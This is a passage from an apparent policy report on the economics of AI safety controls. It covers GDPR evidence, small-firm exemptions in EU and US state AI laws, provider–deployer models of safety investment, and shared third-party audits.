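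Sometimes a provider withdraws from a market and returns after adding controls. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked access from Italy. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and an age check.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied the effect of Italy's sudden block on an AI tool by comparing the hourly coding output of more than 8,000 software developers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about 50 percent in the first two business days and then recovered. Searches for ways around the block and use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose sharply, so the recovery probably came partly from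 developers who had regained access. Because output recovered within days, the block provides little evidence about the effects of a lasting rule.

### What the GDPR changed

The GDPR is the closest precedent for the lasting effects of costly controls. Since May 2018, it has applied to any firm that handles the personal data of people in the EU, and it makes collecting and storing that data more expensive.

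In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to study how firms responded to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). After the law took effect, EU firms reduced their data storage by 26 percent and their processing by 15 percent relative to similar US firms. The researchers estimate that the law acted like a 20 percent increase in the cost of data.

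A drop in stored data may be a success, since the law aims to stop firms from keeping personal data they don't need. The records cover how much data firms stored but not what it contained, so they don't distinguish useful data from data that firms should never have kept.

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They estimate that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. An app that earns almost nothing can't cover even a small fixed cost, just as the retailer with too few replies can't justify controls. The law affected the whole store at once, so the study relies largely on timing, and other changes at Google in the same period could account for some of the exits. Some of the apps that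 left may also have been abandoned or careless with data.

Firms also cut back on suppliers. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside technology vendors that more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, took effect, websites used 15 percent fewer of these vendors for EU visitors. They were more likely to keep the big ones, so the vendor market became 17 percent more concentrated, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share.

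For example, suppose 80 websites use a large vendor and 40 use a small one. If the large vendor loses 4 websites and the small one loses 14, total use falls by 15 percent, but the large vendor's share rises from 67 to 75 percent.

By the end of 2018, total vendor use and concentration had returned to about their earlier levels, except in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. The first reaction may have been partly panic. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the law to six months after. They also found that Google gained share. Websites that the law didn't cover cut back on vendors too, possibly to avoid running two versions of a site. If so, comparing covered websites with uncovered ones understates the law's effect.

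AI assurance could concentrate the market in the same way. A deployer that has to vouch for its supplier will find it easier to choose a large provider with extensive test results than a start-up with none. But the effect on AI as a whole should be smaller, because the GDPR applied to almost every business with European customers, while the AI Act's heaviest duties cover only certain uses.

### Giving up or waiting

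The break-even arithmetic implies that a strictly enforced rule will make some small users abandon AI. Surveys show that firms do abandon AI projects, but for mixed reasons. In a 2025 survey by S&P Global Market Intelligence, 42 percent of companies had scrapped most of their AI initiatives, up from 17 percent a year earlier. Companies named cost, data privacy and security risks as the main obstacles. The 42 percent would include companies that dropped a chatbot because it gave bad answers as well as companies that couldn't afford to monitor one.

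In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of employees who said their organization used AI rose from 34 percent to 71 percent. This rapid growth suggests that the cost of controls was not stopping many firms, but few had to pay for controls in those years, so the rise is little evidence of what firms would do under a strict rule. The EU's postponement of its high-risk duties also gives firms that want to avoid them a reason to launch now and decide about controls later.

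### Buyers who ask for proof

Some firms pay for controls because customers want them. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 83 percent of people said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it had assurance measures, such as monitoring for accuracy or a clear account of who is responsible. Across the 17 countries with earlier data, the figure rose from 72 percent in 2022 to 80 percent in 2024.

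People can say yes to a survey question without giving anything up. Of the eight measures, assurance from an independent third party was the least popular, at 74 percent, and the right to opt out of having one's data used was the most popular, at 86 percent. Consumers may not know what an outside assessor does, or may not expect to see the report.

Business customers have more power because they can require assurance in a contract. In *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*, the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2024) counted 524 firms that sell AI assurance in the UK and estimated that this work adds about £1 billion a year to the economy. Most of these firms also do other work, so the estimate depends on how the researchers divided up their revenue. Still, the figures show that companies pay for assurance before most laws require it.

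AI developers also adopt some controls voluntarily. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most advanced models, and that most such efforts were still voluntary. Someone has to check the controls in these plans, because a plan alone does not show that a company has carried them out.

Evidence from older certificates suggests that assurance can bring in business. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied nearly 1,000 California companies, some of which had adopted ISO 9001, a quality-management standard with certification by outside auditors. Adopters were much less likely to close than matched companies without it, and those that survived had faster growth in sales and employment. Companies that expect to grow may be more inclined to get certified, so the comparison may overstate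 the benefit of certification, and matching only partly corrects for this. Still, many large buyers require ISO 9001 from their suppliers, and they could come to require a certificate for AI management too.

The GDPR had a benefit of this kind for some firms. Aridor, Che and Salz (2023), in *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, used data from a company that serves online travel sites. After websites had to ask for consent, the company could observe 12.5 percent fewer consumers. The remaining consumers could be tracked for longer and were worth more to advertisers on average, which offset some of the loss.

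### Whether controls increase use

Controls could also increase profits by making people willing to use AI more. At 3 million replies a year, the appliance retailer earns $300,000 from less controlled AI and $250,000 from controlled AI. If customers ask 11 percent more questions because they know the answers are checked, the retailer earns as much from controlled AI as it did from less controlled AI.

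Gillespie and colleagues examined which factors are associated with greater use of AI at work among employees whose organizations use it. In their model, an effect of 0.1 means that use rises by a tenth of a standard deviation when one factor rises by a standard deviation and the others stay the same. Understanding AI had the largest effect (0.46), followed by an organization's support for AI through strategy, culture and training (0.23). Trust had little effect (0.05). Governance practices, such as monitoring AI systems and holding someone accountable for them, were associated with slightly less use (−0.09).

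People say that controls would make them trust AI more, but employees under more governance use it slightly less. The survey questioned employees only once, so it can't prove that governance causes the difference. Some of the difference may also be use that firms wanted to stop. Employees under more governance also used AI more carefully, checking outputs and considering the tools' limits (0.11), while those who trusted AI more were less careful (−0.24). Controls that make employees trust AI too much could lead them to stop checking its outputs.

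Experimental results are more favorable for one kind of control, letting people adjust an algorithm's output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to choose between an imperfect algorithm's forecasts and their own. People were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result. Letting a person override the system may therefore increase use at little cost. However, the participants chose for themselves in an experiment, and an employee who must review 400 applications may respond differently.

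### What researchers have measured for AI

| Response | Evidence on AI itself | Evidence from other rules |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use unapproved tools | Measured often, in surveys and on company devices; the role of control costs is unknown | None needed to show that it happens |
| Firms buy cheaper models | Prices and quality are well measured; firms' reasons are not | None |
| Firms avoid a legal category | Few published audits in New York, for unclear reasons; only possibilities for the EU AI Act | Companies that kept their float below the audit threshold |
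| Providers keep products out of a market | Individual cases, and the short-term effect of Italy's ChatGPT block | About a third of apps left Google's store under the GDPR |
| Firms drop or delay AI | Firms' and employees' stated reasons | EU firms stored 26 percent less data under the GDPR |
| Large providers gain share | Not measured | A 17 percent rise in vendor concentration that mostly faded within months |
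| Buyers reward assurance | Stated preferences and a growing assurance industry | Faster growth at companies with ISO 9001 |

Even the studies that measure firms' responses don't show how many more firms would use controls if the controls cost, say, a quarter less, which is the number a regulator would most want. Researchers could make rough estimates for the audit rule and the GDPR by comparing firms that faced the cost with firms that didn't, but few AI rules have been in force long enough for anyone to do the same.

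## Small-firm exemptions in AI law

Lawmakers have had to decide how much of the cost of controls small firms should bear while knowing little about how those firms will respond. Under the audit rule, whether a company needs an auditor's attestation depends largely on its float and revenue. A firm's duties under AI laws depend first on what it does with AI or how large a model it has trained, and some of these laws then lighten the duties of smaller firms.

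### What small firms still have to do

The EU's AI Act does not exempt small firms, though it does exclude research, defense and private use, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Smaller firms get lighter versions of some duties. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, extended this relief to more of them.

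The relief covers small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and "small mid-caps". An SME has fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of up to €50 million or assets of up to €43 million, according to the Luxembourg Chamber of Commerce's *EU policy note omnibus IV*. A small mid-cap exceeds those limits but has fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or assets of up to €129 million. The EU has nearly 38,000 small mid-caps, according to the Portuguese trade agency AICEP.

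The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets providers in both groups document a high-risk system on a simplified form, which outside assessors must accept, and scale their quality management system to their size. It also lets SMEs without ownership ties to other companies simplify parts of that system, which previously only firms with fewer than ten employees could do. ACT, a trade group for small technology firms, had called the high-risk duties disproportionate. It said the amendment addressed several of its members' concerns.

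A provider with 40 employees whose software ranks job applicants must still manage the system's risks, check its training data, test its accuracy, build in logs and human oversight, and assess its own compliance before selling it. These obligations start in December 2027 for hiring tools, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, warns that they take considerable time to meet. A small firm that only buys and uses such a tool gets little from the simpler documentation and quality-system requirements, because those duties fall on providers.

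California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of the duties fall only on large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a short report with each new model, covering its release date, intended uses and types of output, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Both large and smaller frontier developers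 must report critical safety incidents to the state.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same two thresholds. The law does not cover firms that only use other companies' models or build applications on them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Large developers must also file a disclosure statement, renew it every two years and pay a "required share" (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026).

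Colorado's 2024 AI act would have exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from having to carry out risk-management programs and impact assessments, as long as they didn't train the system on their own data. The legislature postponed the act from February to June 2026, then voted in May to replace it. The new law has no exemption for small deployers, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), but it no longer requires the programs or assessments from anyone.

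Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers AI that materially influences important decisions, such as those on hiring, loans or housing. Every deployer must tell people that it uses such a system, explain an unfavorable decision within 30 days, and keep records for three years. People may ask the deployer to correct wrong personal data, and may ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

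| Law | First test | Size test | What firms under the size limit avoid | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk use | Staff, plus turnover or assets | Full-length documents, some quality-system work, the highest fines | Relief in force; duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | Safety framework, risk summaries | In force |
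| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | Safety framework, disclosure statement, payment | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | AI influences an important decision | None | – | Starts 1 January 2027 |

Davis Wright Tremaine cautioned in May 2026 that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the Colorado law (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*).

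### A staffing agency and a room-booking tool

Suppose a staffing agency with 40 employees and $8 million in revenue buys an AI tool and uses it to rank 300,000 job applicants a year. A manufacturer with 6,000 employees and $2 billion in revenue uses AI to assign meeting rooms. If the ranking tool wrongly rejects one applicant in a hundred, it harms 3,000 people a year. The worst error the manufacturer's system can make is to double-book a room. The table shows what would happen if lawmakers used only one measure.

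| Who has duties | Staffing agency | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Firms with 50 or more staff | Exempt | Covered |
| Firms with revenue above $500 million | Exempt | Covered |
| Firms that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Exempt | Exempt |
| Firms that use AI for important decisions | Covered | Exempt |

Only a test based on the type of use puts the duty on the agency and exempts the manufacturer. Colorado's 2024 act tested the type of use first and then applied a staff limit, so it would have excused the agency from most of the duties as well.

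Under Colorado's new law, the agency must explain its decision to perhaps 290,000 rejected applicants, which software can do cheaply. Human review could cost much more. If one rejected applicant in a hundred asks for a five-minute review, the reviews would take about 240 hours and cost $9,700 at $40 an hour. If one in ten asks, they would take about 2,400 hours, more than a full-time employee works in a year. The agency could then argue that granting every request is not commercially reasonable.

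If the agency built the tool itself and sold its rankings in the EU, it would be a provider. Based on Renda and colleagues' figures, a quality system and one product would cost a 50-person company up to €319,000 in the first year. That is about €1 per applicant for the agency, but about €800 per applicant for another 50-person company that ranks 400 people. The second company has a much stronger claim to relief, although both have the same number of employees.

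Staff numbers are easy to check and indicate whether a firm has anyone to handle compliance. Revenue indicates whether it can pay for compliance, but under a revenue test a start-up that has raised $2 billion and sold nothing could train a frontier model and still count as small. New York's RAISE Act, as first signed, would have covered that start-up because it defined large developers as those that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the state has since switched to revenue, which brought the act into line with California's law.

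Training compute is a rough guide to how capable a model is, but not to how firms use it. The type of use is most closely tied to harm, but it is hard to define. Definitions take up about a third of Colorado's 24-page bill, and firms will argue over them. For example, the bill covers software that ranks applicants but not software that only summarizes applications for a recruiter.

### Staying under the limit

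Companies bunched just below the audit rule's $75 million threshold partly because public float was easy to adjust. Headcount is harder to adjust, although a firm can use contractors. Lawmakers have also made it harder for a firm to qualify for exemptions by splitting into small pieces. California counts affiliates' revenue, and the EU doesn't let firms with linked companies use its simplest quality system.

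The EU's size limits also give firms less to gain from staying small, because no provider is exempt from testing. The maximum fine rises sharply above the limits, but the increase costs nothing to a company that complies. For most breaches, the ceiling is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for SMEs and small mid-caps. For a company with a turnover of €150 million, the ceiling would rise from €4.5 million to €15 million when it hired its 750th employee.

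The European Commission still worried that a "cliff-edge" at 250 employees discouraged growth, but its response only moved the edge to 750. In June 2026, EU negotiators agreed to raise the limit to 1,000 employees, according to European Family Businesses' *Small Mid-Caps (SMCs)* (2026). That deal concerns other EU laws, and the AI Act still refers to the definition with the 750 limit. A company with 900 employees could therefore count as a small mid-cap under some EU laws and as a large company under the AI Act.

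Bunching could be sharper at a compute threshold than at one based on share price, which nobody can control exactly. A developer plans its training compute in advance and could stop just short of 10^26 operations. It could also use a large model's outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities, a technique called distillation. New York's act as first signed covered some distilled models, while California's doesn't mention them explicitly. For now, the benefit of staying under the threshold is small. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue mainly avoids a short report on each model and the duty to report critical safety incidents. A larger developer would probably lose more by selling a weaker model than by publishing a safety framework.

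### Faults that stay hidden

Public companies that were exempt saved audit fees every year, while the cost of leaving weak controls unrepaired appeared later and was harder to measure. Their managers at least had to publish an assessment of these controls, so researchers know that many companies left weaknesses in place for years. A firm fully exempt from an AI law would publish nothing, so its faults would be even harder to find.

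This concern applies only weakly to the EU's relief for small firms. Small providers must still test their systems, and providers of hiring tools assess their own compliance regardless of size, so the relief removes no outside check.

The concern is more serious in Colorado, although the state treats all firms alike. An applicant who learns that a tool recorded the wrong degree can have it corrected, but no single applicant can tell that the tool ranks women below equally qualified men, because that requires comparing many applicants. The impact assessments that the state dropped could have included such a comparison. Only the attorney general enforces the new duties, and the legislature set aside $46,190 for this work in the first budget year, enough for 0.4 of a full-time position.

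Exempting frontier developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue saves them little and could leave serious faults hidden. Even The Future Society's highest estimate of the cost of complying with the EU's rules on general-purpose models was little more than 1 percent of the investment in a model. An exemption spares the developer much of that cost, but outsiders lose the published framework describing how the developer guards against catastrophic misuse. California's lawmakers acknowledged in the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that smaller companies' models may also pose significant catastrophic risk.

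### Relief that lasts longer than planned

The SEC postponed the attestation requirement for small companies several times before Congress made their exemption permanent. Colorado likewise postponed its 2024 AI act and then repealed it. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an early draft of California's SB 53 delayed its audit requirement until 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law has no audit requirement.

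The EU's postponement may be permanent for some products. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterward, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A vendor that starts selling a hiring tool to private employers in November 2027 could avoid the duties for as long as it doesn't change the design significantly, which gives it a reason to launch early and put off improvements.

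Relief can also spread to larger firms. The EU extended the simplified quality system from firms with fewer than ten employees to all SMEs, and extended other relief from SMEs to small mid-caps. It also weakened the duty to train staff in using AI for companies of every size, although *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies this change in its recitals partly by the burden on smaller enterprises.

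Two facts suggest that the EU's delay will end. Another delay would need a new law from the Parliament and the member states, whereas the SEC could postpone the audit rule on its own. And according to the recitals, the delay happened because technical standards and assessment bodies were late, a reason that disappears once they are ready. But firms that expect another delay won't build controls, so they will be just as unprepared at each new deadline.

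### For and against exemptions

The main argument for exemptions is that the fixed costs of compliance would lead some small firms to give up useful AI or ignore the rule. Fewer small firms can mean less competition, and Google's gains after the GDPR suggest that costly rules can favor large suppliers. According to the EU's recitals, small mid-caps grow faster and innovate more than SMEs. Small firms may also lack the staff for oversight, since in a five-person company the person who built the AI tool may be the only one able to check it.

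Exemptions also let a regulator concentrate on fewer firms, which matters to an office with less than half a position to spend.

The argument against small-firm exemptions is that harm depends more on how AI is used than on the size of the firm. Exempting small public companies excluded very little public float, but a software company with 30 employees can sell the same AI tool to hundreds of hospitals. Concerns about competition don't always favor exemptions either. If a small agency skips a bias test that its larger rival must buy, it can win business with a lower price while its applicants bear the risk of bias.

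Relief for small firms is easiest to defend when the firm has few employees and its system affects few people, or when the duty is mostly paperwork. Relief from testing is hard to defend for a tool that ranks 300,000 applicants, since even an expensive test costs little per applicant.

### Duties that rise gradually

Lawmakers could make required spending on tests rise gradually with a firm's AI use, instead of imposing it all at one threshold. Suppose firms must buy a €100,000 outside test once they make 100,000 AI decisions a year. A firm at 99,999 would pay €100,000 for one more decision. Suppose instead that required spending rose by €1 for each decision above 50,000, up to €100,000. No decision would add more than €1, and firms would pay the full amount from 150,000 decisions. They would have little reason to keep their number of decisions just below any particular level.

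Raising testing requirements gradually with the number of decisions also has drawbacks. Firms would have to count their decisions honestly, and the regulator would have to specify what half a test includes. Growth would also cost a little more for a wide range of firms, not just for those crossing a single threshold.

The EU's "proportionate" quality systems and Colorado's "commercially reasonable" reviews let duties increase gradually with firm size instead of jumping at a threshold. But neither standard is defined in numbers, so a small firm may need a lawyer to learn what it requires. At the legal rates Renda and colleagues found, ten hours of advice would cost €2,500 to €16,000.

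### Relief with an end date

The JOBS Act's five-year exemption for newly public companies is one model for a temporary exemption in AI law. An AI version could start when a firm first puts a system to high-risk use and end early once the system makes a certain number of decisions. The exemption period should not restart for a new subsidiary, because old businesses could then qualify as new ones, as GE Vernova would under the SEC's 2026 proposal. Five years is probably too long for AI, because a firm may replace a product several times in that period and never test any version.

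Colorado also offers another kind of relief, which is temporary. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a firm 60 days to fix a violation, if a fix is possible, before taking it to court. The provision then expires automatically, so firms that want to keep it will have to persuade the legislature to extend it, whereas opponents of a permanent provision would have to persuade the legislature to repeal it.

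### A smaller check in place of none

An outside reviewer could examine a random sample of decisions. For 1,000 decisions at five minutes each, the staffing agency would pay about €2,670 at Renda and colleagues' labor rate, plus the reviewer's preparation and profit. If 5 percent of the decisions were wrong, the estimate from the sample would usually fall between about 3.6 and 6.4 percent. Reviewing every decision at a firm with only 400 would cost about €1,070, so lower use reduces the cost without any size threshold.

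Such a sample would usually miss rare, serious failures. If one decision in 10,000 went badly wrong, a sample of 1,000 would contain one less than 10 percent of the time. A reviewer who reads applications one at a time may also miss bias against a group. The smaller check therefore suits frequent errors that a person can recognize. A system that could cause rare disasters needs a different test, even if its owner is a small firm.

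### Saying that nobody checked

Lawmakers could let a small firm skip the outside check if it discloses that it did. Public companies already make a similar disclosure in their annual reports, which state whether an auditor attested to their controls. SB 53 requires large frontier developers, but not smaller ones, to report the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a model's risks. Colorado's notices tell applicants that AI influenced a decision, but not whether anyone has tested the AI.

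A disclosure such as "No independent party has tested this tool" would cost almost nothing and would help researchers count the firms that go without independent testing. A regulator would have to penalize false statements, and New York City's hiring law suggests that many firms would disclose nothing if nobody checked. An employer could use the disclosure to choose between two staffing agencies, but a job applicant usually can't choose which tool ranks the application.

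## Ways of sharing and charging for safety costs

An exemption makes controls cheaper for a small firm by requiring less of it, but firms can also cut the cost by sharing controls. Because controls pay for themselves only above F/(d − v) uses a year, an arrangement helps if it lowers the fixed cost F, lowers the per-use cost v, or raises d, the loss that controls save the firm itself. For AI, the most obvious arrangement is for a model's provider to do the safety work once for everyone who deploys it.

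### Why a provider does too little

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) mathematically analyzes a market in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a customer chatbot. The chatbot lowers the agencies' costs but sometimes causes accidents, such as giving a customer bad legal advice about canceling a booking. The agency, not the provider, directly bears the cost of these accidents through fines or a damaged reputation.

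The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model, and each agency then bargains with the provider over its fee. After that, each agency decides how much further training to do with its own data. Finally, the agencies compete for customers. At every step, each company anticipates what the others will do later.

An agency's cost for each unit of service it sells is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

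where k is the agency's own training and n is the provider's, both measured in examples collected (n counts the model's baseline safety as one example). No amount of training removes the cost a, while b sets how much accidents add to it. The exponent β sets how quickly training reduces accidents. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general examples fit an agency's work less well than the agency's own. If ρ is 0.5, 100 examples from the provider are worth 10 of the agency's.

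Each agency trains its chatbot up to the level of safety it finds worth paying for. If the provider does more, the agency does correspondingly less, so the provider's work saves the agency money without making the chatbot safer. The chatbot becomes safer only if the provider goes beyond the level the agency would have reached on its own, in which case the agency stops training altogether.

The provider earns its return on safety training through the fee it negotiates with each agency, which gives it a share of the agency's gains from using the model. The share depends on the provider's bargaining power. If safety training saves an agency $50,000 and the two have equal power, the provider can charge about $25,000 more. It does the training once but collects from every agency, so its return grows with the number of agencies. But because it pays the whole cost and keeps only part of the benefit,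 it may stop training too early.

Suppose there are 20 agencies with the same bargaining power as the provider, and a block of training costs $10,000 whoever does it. With ρ at 0.5, 25 blocks from the provider save each agency five. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to a flat fee, in the range where agencies still do some of their own training.

| | Provider's own choice | Best for the industry |
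|---|---|---|
| Provider's safety spending | $250,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Saving for each agency | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Extra fees from all 20 agencies | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Provider's net gain | $250,000 | $0 |
| Agencies' combined net gain | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Total net gain | $750,000 | $1,000,000 |

If the provider moved to the right-hand column, the agencies would gain $500,000 and the provider would lose $250,000. Together, the agencies could pay the provider to move and still come out ahead, but each agency bargains alone. With 40 agencies, the provider would choose to spend $1 million, but the best level of spending for the industry would rise to $4 million.

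Competition has the opposite effect on the agencies' own spending. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, so agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's combined profits. This is not necessarily too much, because those profits leave out the harm that accidents do to customers. But having more competitors can reduce safety spending, since each agency has fewer customers and gains less from preventing accidents.

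### Flat fees and token fees

Providers often charge by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. Tsoy compares this with a subscription, in which the firm pays a flat fee and then buys tokens at cost. The provider earns more from subscriptions and does at least as much safety training, often more.

A token fee raises an agency's cost of serving each additional customer, so the agency serves fewer customers and loses business to rivals. If the 20 agencies offer moderately similar services (halfway between unrelated and identical in Tsoy's measure), each dollar of token fees costs an agency about $1.28. Each agency will therefore agree to pay less in total, and the provider in the example would spend about $154,000 on safety instead of $250,000.

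However, Tsoy assumes that all firms are identical. A flat fee is a fixed cost, so if every customer paid the same fee, the hiring company with 400 applications would pay 1,000 times as much per application as the retailer with 400,000. Under token fees, the two would pay about the same per application. Subscriptions may therefore fund more safety work but drive away small users. A provider could reduce this problem by charging large customers a higher flat fee, as many software companies already do.

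### Minimum rules, fines and subsidies

Tsoy also examines a rule requiring the agencies' chatbots to reach a minimum level of safety. The rule changes nothing if the minimum is below the level agencies already choose. A minimum above that level makes the chatbots safer, and the provider does at least as much training as before.

A minimum requirement for the provider's training doesn't reduce safety either, but it makes the chatbots safer only if it exceeds the level agencies would reach on their own. Below that level, it mainly saves the agencies money. In the example, requiring $1 million of training raises the total gain by $250,000 but eliminates the provider's gain from safety work. A stricter rule might drive the provider out of the market, just as a strict rule on agencies might lead them to give up the chatbot.

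Larger fines for accidents increase b, which leads to more training but lowers profits and may slow AI adoption. Subsidies raise both safety and profits, but taxpayers fund them, and the effect depends on who receives the money. While the agencies still do some training, a modest subsidy to the provider only replaces some of the agencies' spending, so a regulator that wants safer chatbots should subsidize the agencies. Once the provider does all the training, it should receive the subsidy. Tsoy suggests that the regulator could recover part of the money through taxes, since a subsidy to the provider can raise the industry's total profit.

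These results are mathematical, and nobody has tested them on real AI companies. Tsoy assumes that firms are identical and that regulators enforce every rule perfectly, which New York City has not done with its hiring law. The analysis covers only minor accidents that become predictably rarer with more data, so it can't show whether the market would pay enough to prevent a catastrophe. It also assumes that no firm gains a large enough advantage from AI to drive its rivals out of business.

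### How a weak rule can lower safety

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) reach a different conclusion about rules that apply only to deployers. In their model, a provider builds a general AI system and one deployer adapts it. The two agree on how to split the revenue before either spends on safety. Revenue rises with the safety of the finished product, and each company's cost rises with the square of its contribution to that safety.

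In their main example, the regulator requires the deployer to reach a safety level of 0.49. The table shows what their formulas give if the companies split the revenue evenly.

| Rule | Provider adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Deployer must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
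| Provider must reach 0.50 and deployer 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the product reaches a safety level of 0.50. A required minimum of 0.49 lets the provider stop spending on safety, because the deployer must then reach 0.49 alone or abandon the product. The deployer complies because it still makes a tiny profit. Safety falls only slightly, but the deployer loses nearly all of its profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule will backfire in this way however the companies split the revenue, as long as both get a share.

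Rules that apply to both the provider and the deployer can raise safety and both companies' profits. Without such rules, the two might promise each other to do more for safety, but the deployer would gain by cutting back after the provider had paid for its part. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the simpler costs in Laufer and colleagues' model and to its less direct treatment of competition and bargaining. The most important difference is how the deployer responds to the provider. In Laufer and colleagues' model, an unregulated deployer adds the same amount of safety whatever the provider has done, so if the provider cuts back, the product becomes less safe and both lose revenue. A weak rule protects the provider from that loss by making the deployer make up the shortfall. In Tsoy's model, agencies already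 do this without a rule, so a weak rule gives the provider no new reason to cut back.

It also matters when the parties agree on payment. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies settle their shares before the provider does any safety work, so doing less of it doesn't reduce the provider's share. In Tsoy's model, the provider and the agencies bargain afterward, and a provider that has done little training gets a lower fee because the agencies must do more themselves.

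A large bank that negotiates its own contract is probably closer to Tsoy's model, while a small company that pays the list price is probably closer to Laufer and colleagues' model. A regulator that doesn't know which model applies can set a minimum safety standard for the provider as well. The EU's AI Act similarly places duties on both the developers of general-purpose models and the companies that build high-risk systems.

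### One audit for many customers

Deployers can also share the cost of assurance. In cloud computing, a provider can hire an accounting firm to examine its controls over security and related matters, and give customers the resulting SOC 2 report. Similarly, the PCAOB's standard for financial audits lets the auditor of a company that outsources its payroll use a report by the payroll firm's auditor instead of testing that firm's controls again.

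Suppose an AI provider pays $500,000 for an audit and passes the cost on equally to 1,000 customers. Each pays $500, compared with the $20,000 that the hiring company would pay for its own test. The company might still spend $4,000 on its own checks. Its fixed cost would then be $4,500, or $11.25 per applicant instead of $50.

The company needs to check that the report covers the product it is buying and a recent enough period, and whether the auditor found any problems. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues describe conventional security audits such as SOC 2 as mature and widely adopted, but assessment of AI-specific risks as far less developed. A good SOC 2 report might show that the vendor restricts who can read job applications, but it would not show whether the tool ranks women below equally qualified men.

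The customer is also responsible for its own controls, such as closing former employees' accounts and having recruiters review rejections. SOC reports usually list the controls that the provider expects its customers to operate. Even an audit of the AI itself covers the tool only as the auditor tested it, so the hiring company should try the tool on some of its own past applications, especially if the company has retrained it.

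Brundage and colleagues also warn that some conclusions of AI audits may become misleading within days or weeks. They note that overloaded providers sometimes switch to weaker versions of a model without notice. They recommend that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when those conditions change. Otherwise, a customer relying on a yearly report would not know when to test again.

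Reusing an audit is easier if everyone knows who is responsible for each check. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) presents a prototype that includes a chart of responsibilities and a report template based on accounting assurance. The researchers tried the prototype on a firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing resources, and interviewed six experts. The results were encouraging, but two systems are too few to show whether customers could rely on such reports.

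A mistake in a shared audit also does more harm, because it misleads 1,000 customers at once. The auditor may have a reason to be careless, since the provider pays the auditor and can hire someone else next year. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron, which paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. They suggest that insurers, regulators, business customers or an industry-wide levy could pay instead, but they don't recommend any one of these because there is little evidence on how well they work.

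A levy need not be large. A 0.1 percent levy on providers with combined annual revenue of $100 billion would raise $100 million a year. By comparison, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, receives £66 million a year.

### Other ways to change the break-even scale

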